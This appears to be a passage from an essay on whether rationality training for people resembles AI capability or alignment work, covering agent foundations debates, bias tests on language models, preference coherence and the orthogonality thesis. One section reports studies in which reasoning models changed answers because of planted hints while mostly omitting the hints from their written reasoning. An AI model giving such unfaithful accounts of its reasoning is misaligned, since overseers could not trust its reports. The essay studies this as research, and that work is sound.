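| Growth beyond the human level | Sudden, because AI is much better at designing AI | Gradual | Unsettled |
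| Safety | Transparent designs that people can show to be safe | Black boxes, too complicated for proofs | Black boxes |

The last row counts most heavily against the 2010 conclusion. Developers build a language model by setting up a training procedure that adjusts an enormous number of numerical weights until the model predicts text well. They don't write down how the model should reason, and nobody can read its reasoning off the weights afterwards. These systems don't fit the Swiss army knife picture either, because nobody assembled them from thousands of special-purpose tools. Salamon and colleagues expected a simple recipe to come with a transparent design, but so far a short, general recipe has produced systems that their makers can't explain.

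Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on learning by trial and error, explains in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) why the simple recipe won. He argues that over 70 years the most effective AI methods have been general ones that take advantage of more computing power, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Researchers repeatedly tried to build in human knowledge instead. This was satisfying and helped in the short run, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from people who had scaled up search or learning.

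Chess is his first example. In 1997 a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through huge numbers of possible sequences of moves. Many researchers had spent years on programs that used human understanding of the game, and they complained that this "brute force" was not how people played. The same thing happened about 20 years later in Go, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s competition, speech recognition systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical systems that did much more computation. Computer vision researchers once programmed computers to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but later abandoned this approach for neural networks that learn what to look for.

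Sutton concludes that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run." If he is right, this is bad news for anyone who hopes to improve AI by studying good human reasoners, as Newell and Simon did. His evidence has limits, though. He chose the examples himself, and in most of them success is easy to score because a program either wins or loses. The examples show only which methods perform best, because the contests measured nothing else.

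Sutton thinks search and learning are two of the general principles of intelligence. He calls the contents of minds, such as their ideas about space or objects, "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and he wants AI that can "discover like we can". His view leaves room for a simple theory of how people and machines learn, but hardly any for a simple theory of what they learn.

### Building a mind without understanding it

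Building something without a theory of it doesn't show that no theory exists. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on the mathematics of learning, points out that people built cannons before Newton's mechanics and engines before thermodynamics. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, makes a similar argument using fire. Chemists explained what fire is and why it happens, even though no two logs burn alike and perhaps nobody will ever predict which splinter will become the first ember to float away. An ancient philosopher who noticed this unpredictability might have wrongly decided that fire was beyond understanding.

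Yudkowsky and Soares think that intelligence has regularities of this kind. A bee's brain lets it build hives but not dams, whereas more or less the same human genes produced brains that could chip handaxes and brains that could design nuclear reactors. Evolution can't have provided a separate tool for designing reactors, so humans must have some more general ability. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention patients with amnesia who repeat the same joke word for word, which suggests that a stable calculation produces it each time. They note that computer scientists have already answered some questions that once sounded hopelessly philosophical, such as what makes one hypothesis simpler than another.

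These arguments make it likely that people could understand intelligence in principle. They don't show that the explanation is short or that anyone will find it soon, and Yudkowsky and Soares believe humanity is nowhere near finding it. The handaxe argument also fits Sutton's view, in which the general ability is a way of learning and almost everything else is complicated detail.

Even fully understanding a machine may not help to explain how people reason. Sutton treats Deep Blue, the chess computer of 1997, as a triumph of computing power over insight. Yudkowsky and Soares use it as their example of an AI that people fully understand, because programmers wrote its code by hand. Both descriptions are correct. Anyone who can read the code can find out why Deep Blue chose a move, but a chess pupil can't learn to examine millions of positions a second.

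### Momentum or fitness?

Richard Ngo once doubted that intelligence had a simple theory, though he now holds that the principles of agency are scale-free. His phrase "realism about rationality" dates to September 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki that maps the dispute. Ngo's essay compared three useful concepts: momentum in physics, evolutionary fitness in biology and intelligence in AI. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can use it to calculate exactly how two billiard balls will move after they collide. Biologists have no such formula for calculating an organism's fitness from simpler traits. Thick fur helps a fox in the Arctic and harms it in a desert, and how much it helps also depends on the fox's other traits, its prey and its rivals. Ngo argued that a full account of an organism's fitness would have to describe more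 or less the whole organism and its environment, so the lack of a formula isn't just a gap in biologists' knowledge.

A realist about rationality, in his sense, thinks that intelligence is more like momentum. Ngo listed ideas that seem natural to someone with this outlook, including these:

- A simple and powerful theory describes human intelligence, or intelligence in general.
- There is an ideal theory of how to make decisions.
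- Advanced AI will very likely be an agent.
- The evidence for a claim determines an objectively right degree of belief in it, even for a reasoner with limited computing power.
- Aumann's agreement theorem, which proves that ideal reasoners with the same starting assumptions cannot knowingly disagree, is relevant to human beings.
- Some kinds of moral reasoning are simply correct, as in mathematics.
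- Contradictory preferences are a serious fault, even in someone who is good at avoiding Dutch books and money pumps.

He didn't claim that all these ideas were false. He didn't count AIXI as a simple theory of intelligence, for the same reason that he didn't count physics as a simple description of biology. He was doubtful mainly because every intelligence we can examine is messy, whether human, animal or neural network. He acknowledged that people can reason about things their ancestors never encountered, which counts in favour of realism. But animals can also thrive in new environments, and that doesn't make fitness any easier to put into equations.

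Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, replied to this criticism that he thinks rationality is closer to fitness than to momentum, but that the difference matters less than Ngo supposed. Nobody can write a formula for a fox's fitness, yet the theory of evolution explains a lot about foxes. It also supports further theories, such as the one explaining why animals make sacrifices for their relatives. Demski hopes for a theory of rational agents that would explain minds as well as evolution explains living things. *Embedded Agency* aims higher still, seeking to explain Emmy, the agent inside her own world, as well as AIXI explains Alexei.

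Rohin Shah answered that a theory has to be very precise before engineers can build much on it. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about the circuits underneath. Other programmers can then add layers on top of her work, eventually producing a search engine. If each layer were only roughly right, the errors would accumulate. An imprecise theory still supports conclusions close to its own subject, such as that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. Shah expects any theory of rationality to be imprecise, and he thinks real AI systems are too many layers away from it for it to make them safe. He agreed with Demski that researchers can learn more about ideal reasoning, but disagreed that they will do so in time to affect real systems.

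Demski was almost as pessimistic about the timing. He works on the theory anyway because he is even more pessimistic about aligning AI without it. He also disputed the need for precision at every layer. Computer security specialists look for an argument that depends on only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, and they don't need an exact model of every attacker. Shah replied that the assumptions would have to be about the system developers actually build, and that an imprecise theory would not give anyone much confidence in those assumptions.

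Kosoy defended a view closer to realism. She wrote that we expect a fairly simple theory of how planets form continents, covering which shapes are possible and which are likely, even though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. In her analogy, a human brain is like one particular coastline, full of accidents, while a theory of intelligence would describe the whole range of possible minds. Another commenter objected that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps by the obvious method. A cleverer but more complicated method takes about n^2.8, which for grids 1,000 wide cuts a billion steps to roughly 250 million, ignoring constant factors. Methods that take about n^2.4 steps are far more complicated still.

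Kosoy answered that a simple theory could still describe this situation. Perhaps there is a best possible exponent, and mathematicians can find and understand a method that comes as close to it as they like. Or perhaps the methods become endlessly more complicated as they improve, and mathematicians can prove that. In either case they would know how performance depends on complexity. This is a good reply for theorists, but it means conceding that the best algorithm for thinking might be too complicated for anyone to understand, and a teacher would want to know the algorithm.

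Issa Rice's wiki notes that Ngo and Shah raised different objections. Ngo doubted that there was a mathematical theory to discover, while Shah doubted that discovering one would help with alignment. This helps explain why the participants couldn't agree on what their disagreement was.

### The dispute over agent foundations

The practical question is whether agent foundations, the search for a mathematical account of reasoning and goal-directed agents, is worth doing. Alex Altair defended the field in *Agent foundations* (August 2025). He studies a real phenomenon, but almost entirely by trying to prove theorems. He wrote that he could not run experiments on powerful agents because they did not exist yet and would be too dangerous to create, and that existing AI models did not show the behaviour he wanted to understand. He follows the example of the theory of computation. In 1936, before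 anyone had built a modern computer, Alan Turing worked out what computers can and cannot do, and Altair doubts that experiments helped him.

Two commenters pointed out that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics, not to build better computers, and Altair admitted that he was unsure of the history. A long anonymous critique argued that computation turned out to have an elegant theory but many other intuitive ideas do not, and that Altair had just assumed agency was like computation. The critic added that famous theories that began as pure thought are a biased sample, since we rarely hear about the elegant ones that came to nothing. Researchers can also already study humans and current AI models as agents, and the critic asked why a theory of agency that applies to neither should apply to the first dangerous AI. This objection gets stronger as the available AI models become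 more capable.

The commenter aysja replied with a list of concepts that came largely from philosophical and mathematical thinking, including information theory, Turing machines and much of Galileo's physics. Aysja added that most experiments also lead nowhere, so theory's failures alone are no reason to give up on it. The critic answered that the successful theories survived because scientists later tested them hard. Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, a branch of physics that its critics accuse of avoiding any possible test.

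Altair replied to Showell that he does want a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems. But after more than three years of work, he has no theory that makes claims strong enough to check, and he expects to need several more years. Another commenter, Cole Wyeth, said he had predicted from ideas like Solomonoff induction that language models would be reasonably good, without special training, at predicting the kind of data it describes. They apparently are, although he called the evidence very loose.

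The anonymous critic had quoted an old exchange in which someone compared realists to early astronomers, who wrongly thought that planets move in circles but were right to look for a simple law. Ngo had replied that planets are unusually easy to describe mathematically, and that sociologists studying happiness would learn more from experiments than from elegant equations. About a month after Altair's post, Ngo wrote in the same discussion that he had changed his position dramatically and now endorsed something very close to the realism he had criticised. He had shown signs of this change in March 2022, on the podcast episode *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. When the host asked why anyone should treat intelligence as a single quantity, Ngo said he hoped for a more precise theory, and used the concept of energy as a comparison.

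Ngo now thinks that researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He also endorsed another commenter's description of a rich existing field of study that includes Pascal on probability, Darwin on evolution, Gödel on logic, Turing on computation and Chomsky on syntax, and he would add game theory. These comments explain what he believes better than why he changed his mind. He didn't return to his original argument that real minds are messy, and the list contains many partial theories rather than the one simple theory that realists expected. It also includes Darwin, although Ngo had used fitness as his example of something that is hard to describe with simple equations.

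Even people who like the field remain divided. Mateusz Bagiński, who found Altair's post helpful, thinks agency may turn out to resemble computation or the complex systems that scientists have to observe and simulate because no theorem predicts their behavior. He considers this an open empirical question. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, a sympathetic response from November 2025, notes that people don't seem to agree even on what the field is. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, a researcher in the field writes that an additional person would do more good by helping to slow AI down than by joining the field, but that his own talent for theory is reason enough for him to stay.

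### What each answer would mean for teachers and researchers

If intelligence has a theory as precise as that of momentum, AI researchers stand to gain most, because they could design systems whose workings people understand and prove things about them before switching them on. Demski thinks better understanding is practically essential for aligning AI with high confidence, though he admits it could also speed up work on capability. A rationality teacher could use the theory to work out what a sound reasoner would do with an unfamiliar problem, but would still have to find exercises that get students to do it.

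If rationality is more like fitness, where a trait that helps foxes may do nothing for fish, teachers and researchers could exchange ideas but would have to test each one separately in people and in machines. Looking for evidence against one's own view might help students, and something similar might help when training a machine, but success in one case would be only weak evidence about the other.

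If no simple theory explains all intelligent reasoning, that would weaken the case for a single research project more than the case for rationality training. Ngo pointed out in 2018 that one can believe people can and should be more rational without being a realist about rationality. A rationality course succeeds if its students make better decisions afterward, whether or not a simple theory explains why.

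Sutton's lesson would lead teachers and AI researchers to opposite policies. He grants that if computing power stayed constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. AI developers can usually expect more computing power within a few years, but a student's brain will be no faster at the end of a course, and she will never play the millions of practice games that a Go program plays against itself. It therefore makes sense for her to learn what other people have discovered, such as how to allow for the rarity of a disease when reading a test result. On Sutton's account, an AI researcher who spent years building the same knowledge into a machine would probably be wasting his time.

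## Whether trained AI models reason as people do

Language models absorb a great deal of human knowledge by training on text that people wrote, and they may absorb human mistakes in the same way. If models make the same mistakes as people, for the same reasons, psychologists' remedies for poor reasoning might also work on models, even if no simple theory explains both kinds of mind.

### How training could copy, remove or add errors

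Developers split an enormous collection of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text plausibly.

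That doesn't make it a useful assistant, since a question can plausibly be followed by another question. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions followed by good answers, which is called instruction tuning. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some scores reflect which answers human raters preferred, and others come from automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. Reasoning models get a lot of practice on problems that a program can check, and they learn to write out long working before they answer.

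Suppose people's guesses about what a house is worth tend to be too close to the asking price. A model that predicts their writing well will make the same error, because copying it improves the prediction. But the training text also includes psychology textbooks that explain the error, so the model may learn the right answer to a famous test. Rewards for correct answers could remove the error, as long as the practice problems include it and a program can detect it. Human ratings could add a new error, because the model learns to agree with raters if they give higher scores to answers that agree with them.

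Two older findings that Kraishan (2026) cites in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* are consistent with this. Hagendorff and colleagues found in 2023 that intuitive errors seen in earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. Itzhak and colleagues found in 2024 that instruction tuning can introduce biases that the original model lacked.

### What the classic tests show

Kraishan gave seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen 30 short management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision came in two versions with the same relevant information. One version added a feature that shouldn't affect the choice, such as an irrelevant number. The score is the change in the model's average answer, as a share of the whole scale:

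s = k × (μT − μC) ÷ (n − 1)

Here μT is the average answer with the added feature, μC is the average without it, and n is the number of options. k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction people's answers usually shift. If k is +1 and the average answer on an 11-option scale moves from 5 to 6.6, the score is 0.16.

| Bias | The usual human error | Mean score | Direction in the models |
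|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates drift towards a number mentioned beforehand | +0.163 | Human direction in all seven |
| Framing | Choices change when the same outcomes appear as losses instead of gains | −0.336 | Opposite in all seven |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than equal gains | −0.586 | Opposite in all seven, but not statistically reliable |
| Confirmation | People favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | Opposite in all seven, but not statistically reliable |
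| Escalation of commitment | People keep investing in a failing plan because they have already invested | −0.070 | Opposite in all seven, but not statistically reliable |
| Availability | Events seem likelier if examples come easily to mind | −0.035 | No clear pattern |

A negative score means that the framing shifted a model's answers in the opposite direction from people's. That isn't a sign of good reasoning, because a model unaffected by the framing would score zero. Loss aversion may be an exception, because the models' choices there resembled those of someone who maximises expected value. Kraishan hypothesises that training models to give "rational" answers may have pushed them past neutrality.

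Longer reasoning did not reduce bias. Reasoning models scored 0.031 worse than their non-reasoning counterparts, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no written reasoning to an average of about 620 tokens, and its bias stayed the same. The experiment provides little evidence about much longer reasoning, because the other models hardly changed how much they wrote when Kraishan raised the limit. The sample was also small, with five decisions per bias, and developers have since released stronger models.

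*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), a much larger survey, found that human-like errors were common. It collected 2.8 million responses from 45 models to variations on 220 scenarios, and the models' answers matched a human bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of instances. According to Kraishan, two reasoning models in that survey, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, resisted framing better than the others but showed no comparable improvement on other biases. The evidence that reasoning models make a human error less often is therefore strongest for framing, although Kraishan's results suggest that a reversed error may replace it.

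Studies disagree about how prone AI models are to anchoring, the tendency to move an estimate towards a number they have been shown. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had models negotiate prices and found that reasoning models anchored less. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a similar result for larger and reasoning models from Huang and colleagues, but also an experiment by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models kept anchoring even when told to ignore the number. Some of the disagreement may come from the kind of number used. A seller's asking price is some evidence of what a house is worth, while a random number is not, so moving towards a number is not always a mistake. To account for this, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* presents the same number either as the output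 of a random generator or as a figure from a reliable source.

Whether models show confirmation bias also depends on the test. *DERELAB* (2026) measured how models revise a conclusion when new evidence goes against it, and found the bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. The bias was usually stronger with rules that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly", which fails for penguins. Switching on extended thinking suppressed it in one model, Qwen3-32B. Kraishan's tests on management decisions found no such bias and no benefit from thinking, so neither study's result should be generalized to all confirmation bias.

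Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" sounds fine, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would prove that dogs are flowers. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models reasoned more accurately when the conclusion agreed with ordinary beliefs, and suggests that human ratings during training may reinforce this bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found that putting worked examples in the prompt made models worse at such arguments, although a teacher would expect examples to help a student. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) found that a problem's logical form affected the accuracy of both people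 and models, but by different amounts.

*CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, which found that GPT-4 neglected base rates, such as the rarity of a disease, about as often as people do. This is the clearest comparison with people on base rates, but it is already old. It doesn't show whether the newest reasoning models, which have had far more practice at arithmetic, still make the error.

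### Whether preferences become more coherent

Coherence is a different test from the bias experiments because it concerns how a model's choices fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty. "Preference" here means a regular pattern of choice, whether or not the model feels anything. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then fitted a model in which every outcome x has an average utility μx and a variance σx²:

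P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

The normal cumulative distribution function, Φ, turns the difference in average utility into a probability. If a kayak has an average utility of 1 and a parrot has 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak 84% of the time.

If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like the professor's circular preferences over jobs. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. As models grew, their fitted utilities predicted new choices better, and the utility of a gamble came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. In their results for GPT-4o, one Japanese life had roughly the same utility as ten American lives.

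As models got larger, their rankings became more coherent, but their choices about time also became more like people's in one inconsistent way. When choosing between $1,000 now and more money later, larger models more closely fitted a hyperbolic pattern, which people also tend to show. Someone with this pattern may take $1,000 today over $1,100 next month, yet prefer $1,100 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve. A year later, she will want to switch to the $1,000.

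The method also requires the model to pick one of two options. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever was labelled option A. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000, and the car when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always pick A" as a way of expressing indifference, but it could equally be one of Thornley's preferential gaps. An experimenter could tell the two apart by adding a few dollars to the $3,000, as Thornley did with the Fabergé egg.

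In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of lives in 11 countries with GPT-4o but added a neutral option, which the model chose every time. When they removed the option, the model again valued the lives unequally. This was not an exact replication, because they averaged ratings, while Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates from fitted curves. The neutral answers also do not prove that the inequality was an artefact. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model might deny any such preference if asked directly. Similarly, a recruiter may sincerely say that nationality makes no difference to her and still favour some nationalities across hundreds of close decisions.

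Critics also complain that such measurements change with the wording, which is a serious problem for questionnaires. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5's economic position differed by 2.125 points between two language versions of a political test. After the questions were reworded, the difference shrank to 0.031 points and changed direction. Choices between two options are less sensitive to wording. When Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o with typing errors, new phrasings and seven languages, its rankings stayed much the same.

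Changing the task affects a model's choices more than changing the wording does. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) placed the choices inside tasks such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. Across five models and more than 1.2 million choices, the broad ranking of outcomes stayed the same, but the exchange rates between them typically changed by a factor of 2.47. With a change of that size, a model that trades ten lives for one in an essay could trade about 25 for one, or four for one, in a news article. A figure for how a model values lives therefore means little unless it is reported with the task.

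Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, strengthened the case for coherence by making 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models again had fewer preference cycles. But a model can rank outcomes consistently without being motivated by its ranking. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, promised seven models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. The models had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. AI judges that didn't know which was which picked the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. When the models were simply urged to do well, the judges picked the urged version 76.8% of the time.

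### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe what causes their own judgements. In one experiment, shoppers picked the best of several identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. They said they had chosen on quality, and almost all denied that position had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain themselves with a plausible, but sometimes wrong, theory of why someone would act that way.

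Researchers test models in a similar way by planting a hint. In the procedure described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model answers a multiple-choice question, then sees it again with an added line saying that a Stanford professor favours a different answer. If the model switches to the professor's answer, the experimenters check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. Kraishan cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, who found that reasoning models mentioned a hint in only a minority of the cases where it changed their answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Three reasoning models were substantially more honest about hints than ordinary models, though the experiment used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions.

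*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to look for evidence for answer C, and that evidence might then produce the answer. The reasoning would be incomplete, but every step in it would have contributed to the answer. Conversely, a model can mention a hint that had no effect on it.

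The shoppers explained a choice they had already made, while a reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Experimenters can cut that reasoning short, insert a mistake or reword it, and then see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* describes experiments of this kind on Claude models. Both people and models can leave out what influenced them, but because researchers can edit a model's reasoning and not a shopper's thoughts, they have a much better chance of finding out whether the model's stated reasons affected its answer.

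### Whether "consider the opposite" carries over

Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a remedy for biased reasoning in 1984. Students with strong views on capital punishment read about one study suggesting that it deters murder and another suggesting that it doesn't. Readers in this position usually find fault with the study they dislike. The students were less biased when told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had been the opposite, but telling them to be fair and unbiased did not help.

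*Could you be wrong* (2025) cites this work and proposes a similar prompt that asks models whether their answer could be wrong. Other instructions have had modest effects. Kraishan told models to restate every number in a problem before answering. Anchoring fell on all five problems, but the average drop was 0.015, less than a tenth of the original effect, and was not quite statistically significant. Restating a number is different from imagining the opposite result, so this doesn't show whether the 1984 instruction would work.

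A direct test would be easy to run. An experimenter could show a model two versions of the same study with opposite results, in separate conversations, and compare how it rates the methods, both with and without the instruction. A developer could even skip the instruction and average the two ratings. That remedy would hardly work for a student, because she would remember the first version when she read the second.

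Some methods that reduce bias in people also work on models. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, adapted five methods that reduce stereotyping in people and applied them to three models through examples, further training and guided revision of answers. Revision, alone or combined with training, ranked highest among the methods they compared. Their best results cut average bias to 2% while keeping reasoning accuracy at 90%. Bias also fell on kinds of stereotype that the training had not covered. This is good evidence about stereotypes, but they did not test errors such as anchoring. *CogBias* cites more closely related evidence on judgement, that stating a problem as counts of people, such as 9 out of 108, reduces base-rate neglect in both people and models.

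### What a shared error shows about its cause

Restating a problem as counts of people helps both humans and models, but this does not show that they neglect base rates for the same reason. Counts shorten the calculation, which should help any reasoner that is prone to mistakes in longer ones, however it reasons. Similarly, a model may anchor because it has learned to continue text as people would, while the people who wrote the text anchored for some other reason. In that case the human error caused the model's error, but the two have different mechanisms.

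Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, distinguish outward familiarity, where a system acts as people do, from inward familiarity, where the same mechanisms produce its behaviour as in people. Tests of bias measure only outward familiarity. Their analogy is flight, which evolved separately in different lineages and works differently in each. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn that an error no person would make doesn't by itself show a lack of intelligence. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a poodle has a blind spot, as people do with optical illusions.

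Differences in behaviour are also weak evidence about causes. The reversed framing effect looks unlike anything human, but it could have begun as an ordinary human error that later training overcorrected. Claude Haiku 4.5 also showed anchoring, which looks human, and the effect did not shrink when the model wrote more reasoning. According to the standard account, anchoring in people comes from fast thinking, and slow thinking should correct it. Either the written reasoning isn't slow thinking in the relevant sense, or the account of people is wrong.

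Developers can keep a copy of a model from each stage of training and test them all to narrow down the cause of a bias, whereas psychologists have no earlier copy of a person to test. When a bias shows up only after instruction tuning, as in the work of Itzhak and colleagues, learning to predict human text cannot fully explain it.

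## Whether training a person to reason resembles making AI more capable or making it safe

A language model that no longer anchors on a seller's asking price will negotiate better for anyone who uses it, including a swindler. Removing the bias makes the model more capable but doesn't change the goals it works toward. People disagree about whether the same is true of a person who learns to reason better. In 2022 Anna Salamon, whose efforts led to CFAR, debated this with a commenter on LessWrong.

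### Salamon's exchange with a commenter

Another participant warned against combining a rationality camp with an AI safety camp. This participant expected talk of AI safety to pull people away from reality because the field gives no quick feedback. Salamon, who had described how CFAR's combination of the two fell short, replied that work on basic questions, such as what intelligence is, sometimes does give feedback fairly soon. She also thought this work had improved the rationality curriculum.

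She then started the argument by claiming that the two kinds of research would go very well together as long as the people involved kept their motives pure. One is about how to build aligned intelligence in a machine, and the other is about how to build it in humans and groups of humans. She thought researchers could take inspiration from the analogies and run somewhat different checks on each. Her best guess was that Yudkowsky's thinking about each subject had partly caused his thinking about the other.

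The commenter doubted that teaching rationality aligns anyone. It makes people more capable, but their moral views may not converge no matter how long they reflect. Salamon might answer that people are already aligned with one another, but then, the commenter wrote, she would still be working on capability in people and on alignment in machines. Teaching rationality therefore looked to the commenter more like research on AI capability than on alignment.

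Salamon called this view natural and clear but disagreed with it. In her experience, an instructor is often trying to align a person's internal processes with truth-seeking, so that the person reasons instead of rationalising. She described human beings as partly a coalition of processes that waste effort "bamboozling one another" or pursue "lost purposes", aims that have outlived the reason for them. She considered groups worse, because their members may trick each other over who gets control, credit or blame, or push a plan through for political reasons, instead of working out together what is true.

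Separately, she said that helping someone to "see and reason and care" probably makes them act more ethically. She admitted that this was not at all obvious and that she had given no persuasive argument for it.

The first of these arguments largely persuaded the commenter that people can seek the truth because they want to or think they ought to, as well as because it is useful. The commenter no longer thought they disagreed, but might need to think about it more. The point about conduct did not change the commenter's view, because they already believed it. They reasoned that if better reasoning happens to make people kinder, teachers get alignment "for free" because of how humans are built, without working on it directly.

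The commenter also gave an example from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction. Harry's dealings with Draco Malfoy looked to the commenter more like aligning Draco than making him more capable. The example illustrates the idea but doesn't test it, because Yudkowsky decided how Draco would respond.

### A manager and a failing project

Suppose a manager has spent £2 million of his firm's money on new warehouse software. Finishing it will cost another £1 million. If it works it will be worth £3 million, but on the evidence it has only a 20% chance of working. The expected value of continuing is 0.2 × £3 million − £1 million, a loss of £400,000, so he should cancel. Any of three faults could explain why he defends the project anyway.

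He may miscalculate by counting the £2 million already spent as a cost of cancelling, although the firm has lost that money whatever he decides.

He may do the sum correctly but deceive himself about the chance of success, putting it at 50%, which turns the loss into an expected gain of £500,000. Because cancelling would embarrass him, he searched every discouraging test report for flaws and accepted every encouraging one. This is motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants.

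Or he may want the wrong thing. He knows the project will probably fail, but he gets a bonus if it is still running in December.

| Remedy | The manager who miscalculates | The manager who deceives himself | The manager who wants his bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better calculation | Cancels | Continues, since his sum was already correct | Continues, and may hide the loss better |
| Less motivated reasoning | Continues | Cancels | Continues |
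| More concern for the firm | Continues | Continues, since he thinks the project helps the firm | Cancels |

Each remedy fixes only one of the three faults. Better calculation clearly improves capability. More concern for the firm improves alignment, if we treat the firm as the "user" whose intentions the manager is supposed to serve.

Training that reduces motivated reasoning is harder to classify. The self-deceiving manager sincerely wants the firm to do well, but the part of his thinking that weighs the test reports is biased toward sparing him embarrassment. Correcting that bias aligns this part of his thinking with what he wants, which is the alignment Salamon had in mind. But suppose the manager who wants his bonus also deceives himself about how likely the auditors are to catch him. If he learns to judge that risk honestly, his thinking serves his goals better, but he cheats more carefully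 and the firm is worse off.

Salamon was therefore talking about alignment within a person, while the commenter was at first talking about alignment between a person and everyone else. AI safety researchers worry mostly about alignment between a system and the people it affects. A powerful AI that reasoned with perfect honesty internally but had a harmful goal would be extremely dangerous.

### The orthogonality thesis

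The commenter's first position resembles a well-known claim about AI, the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on its final goals, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. By "intelligence" Bostrom means something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. For example, an agent could be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

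The thesis has a few exceptions. A very simple system may not be able to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is truly good and then want it. David Hume held that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire. If he was right, discovering what is good wouldn't be enough to make the agent want it, but Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. He argues that an agent's other desires might override its moral beliefs, or that it might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty people need to grasp moral truths. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit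 calls this irrational, and Bostrom replies that the man could still plan impeccably.

The thesis concerns what is possible, and Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that a given combination would be easy to build. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as impractical theoretical models such as AIXI and as physically possible machines.

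As a claim about possibility, the thesis fits people fairly well within the range of human goals. A gifted chemist can work on vaccines or on nerve gas. But the thesis doesn't cover whether improving a student's reasoning will change that student's goals, which a rationality instructor needs to know. People of the same height can have very different weights, yet a child who grows taller nearly always gets heavier. In the same way, clever people could have very different goals even if learning to reason well usually changed a person's goals in one direction.

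We have some reason to expect such changes in people. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a post on a philosophy blog, points out that Bostrom answers critics by supposing that an AI could have stable, overwhelming final goals. Few people have goals like that. Bostrom observes that humans often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what they are.

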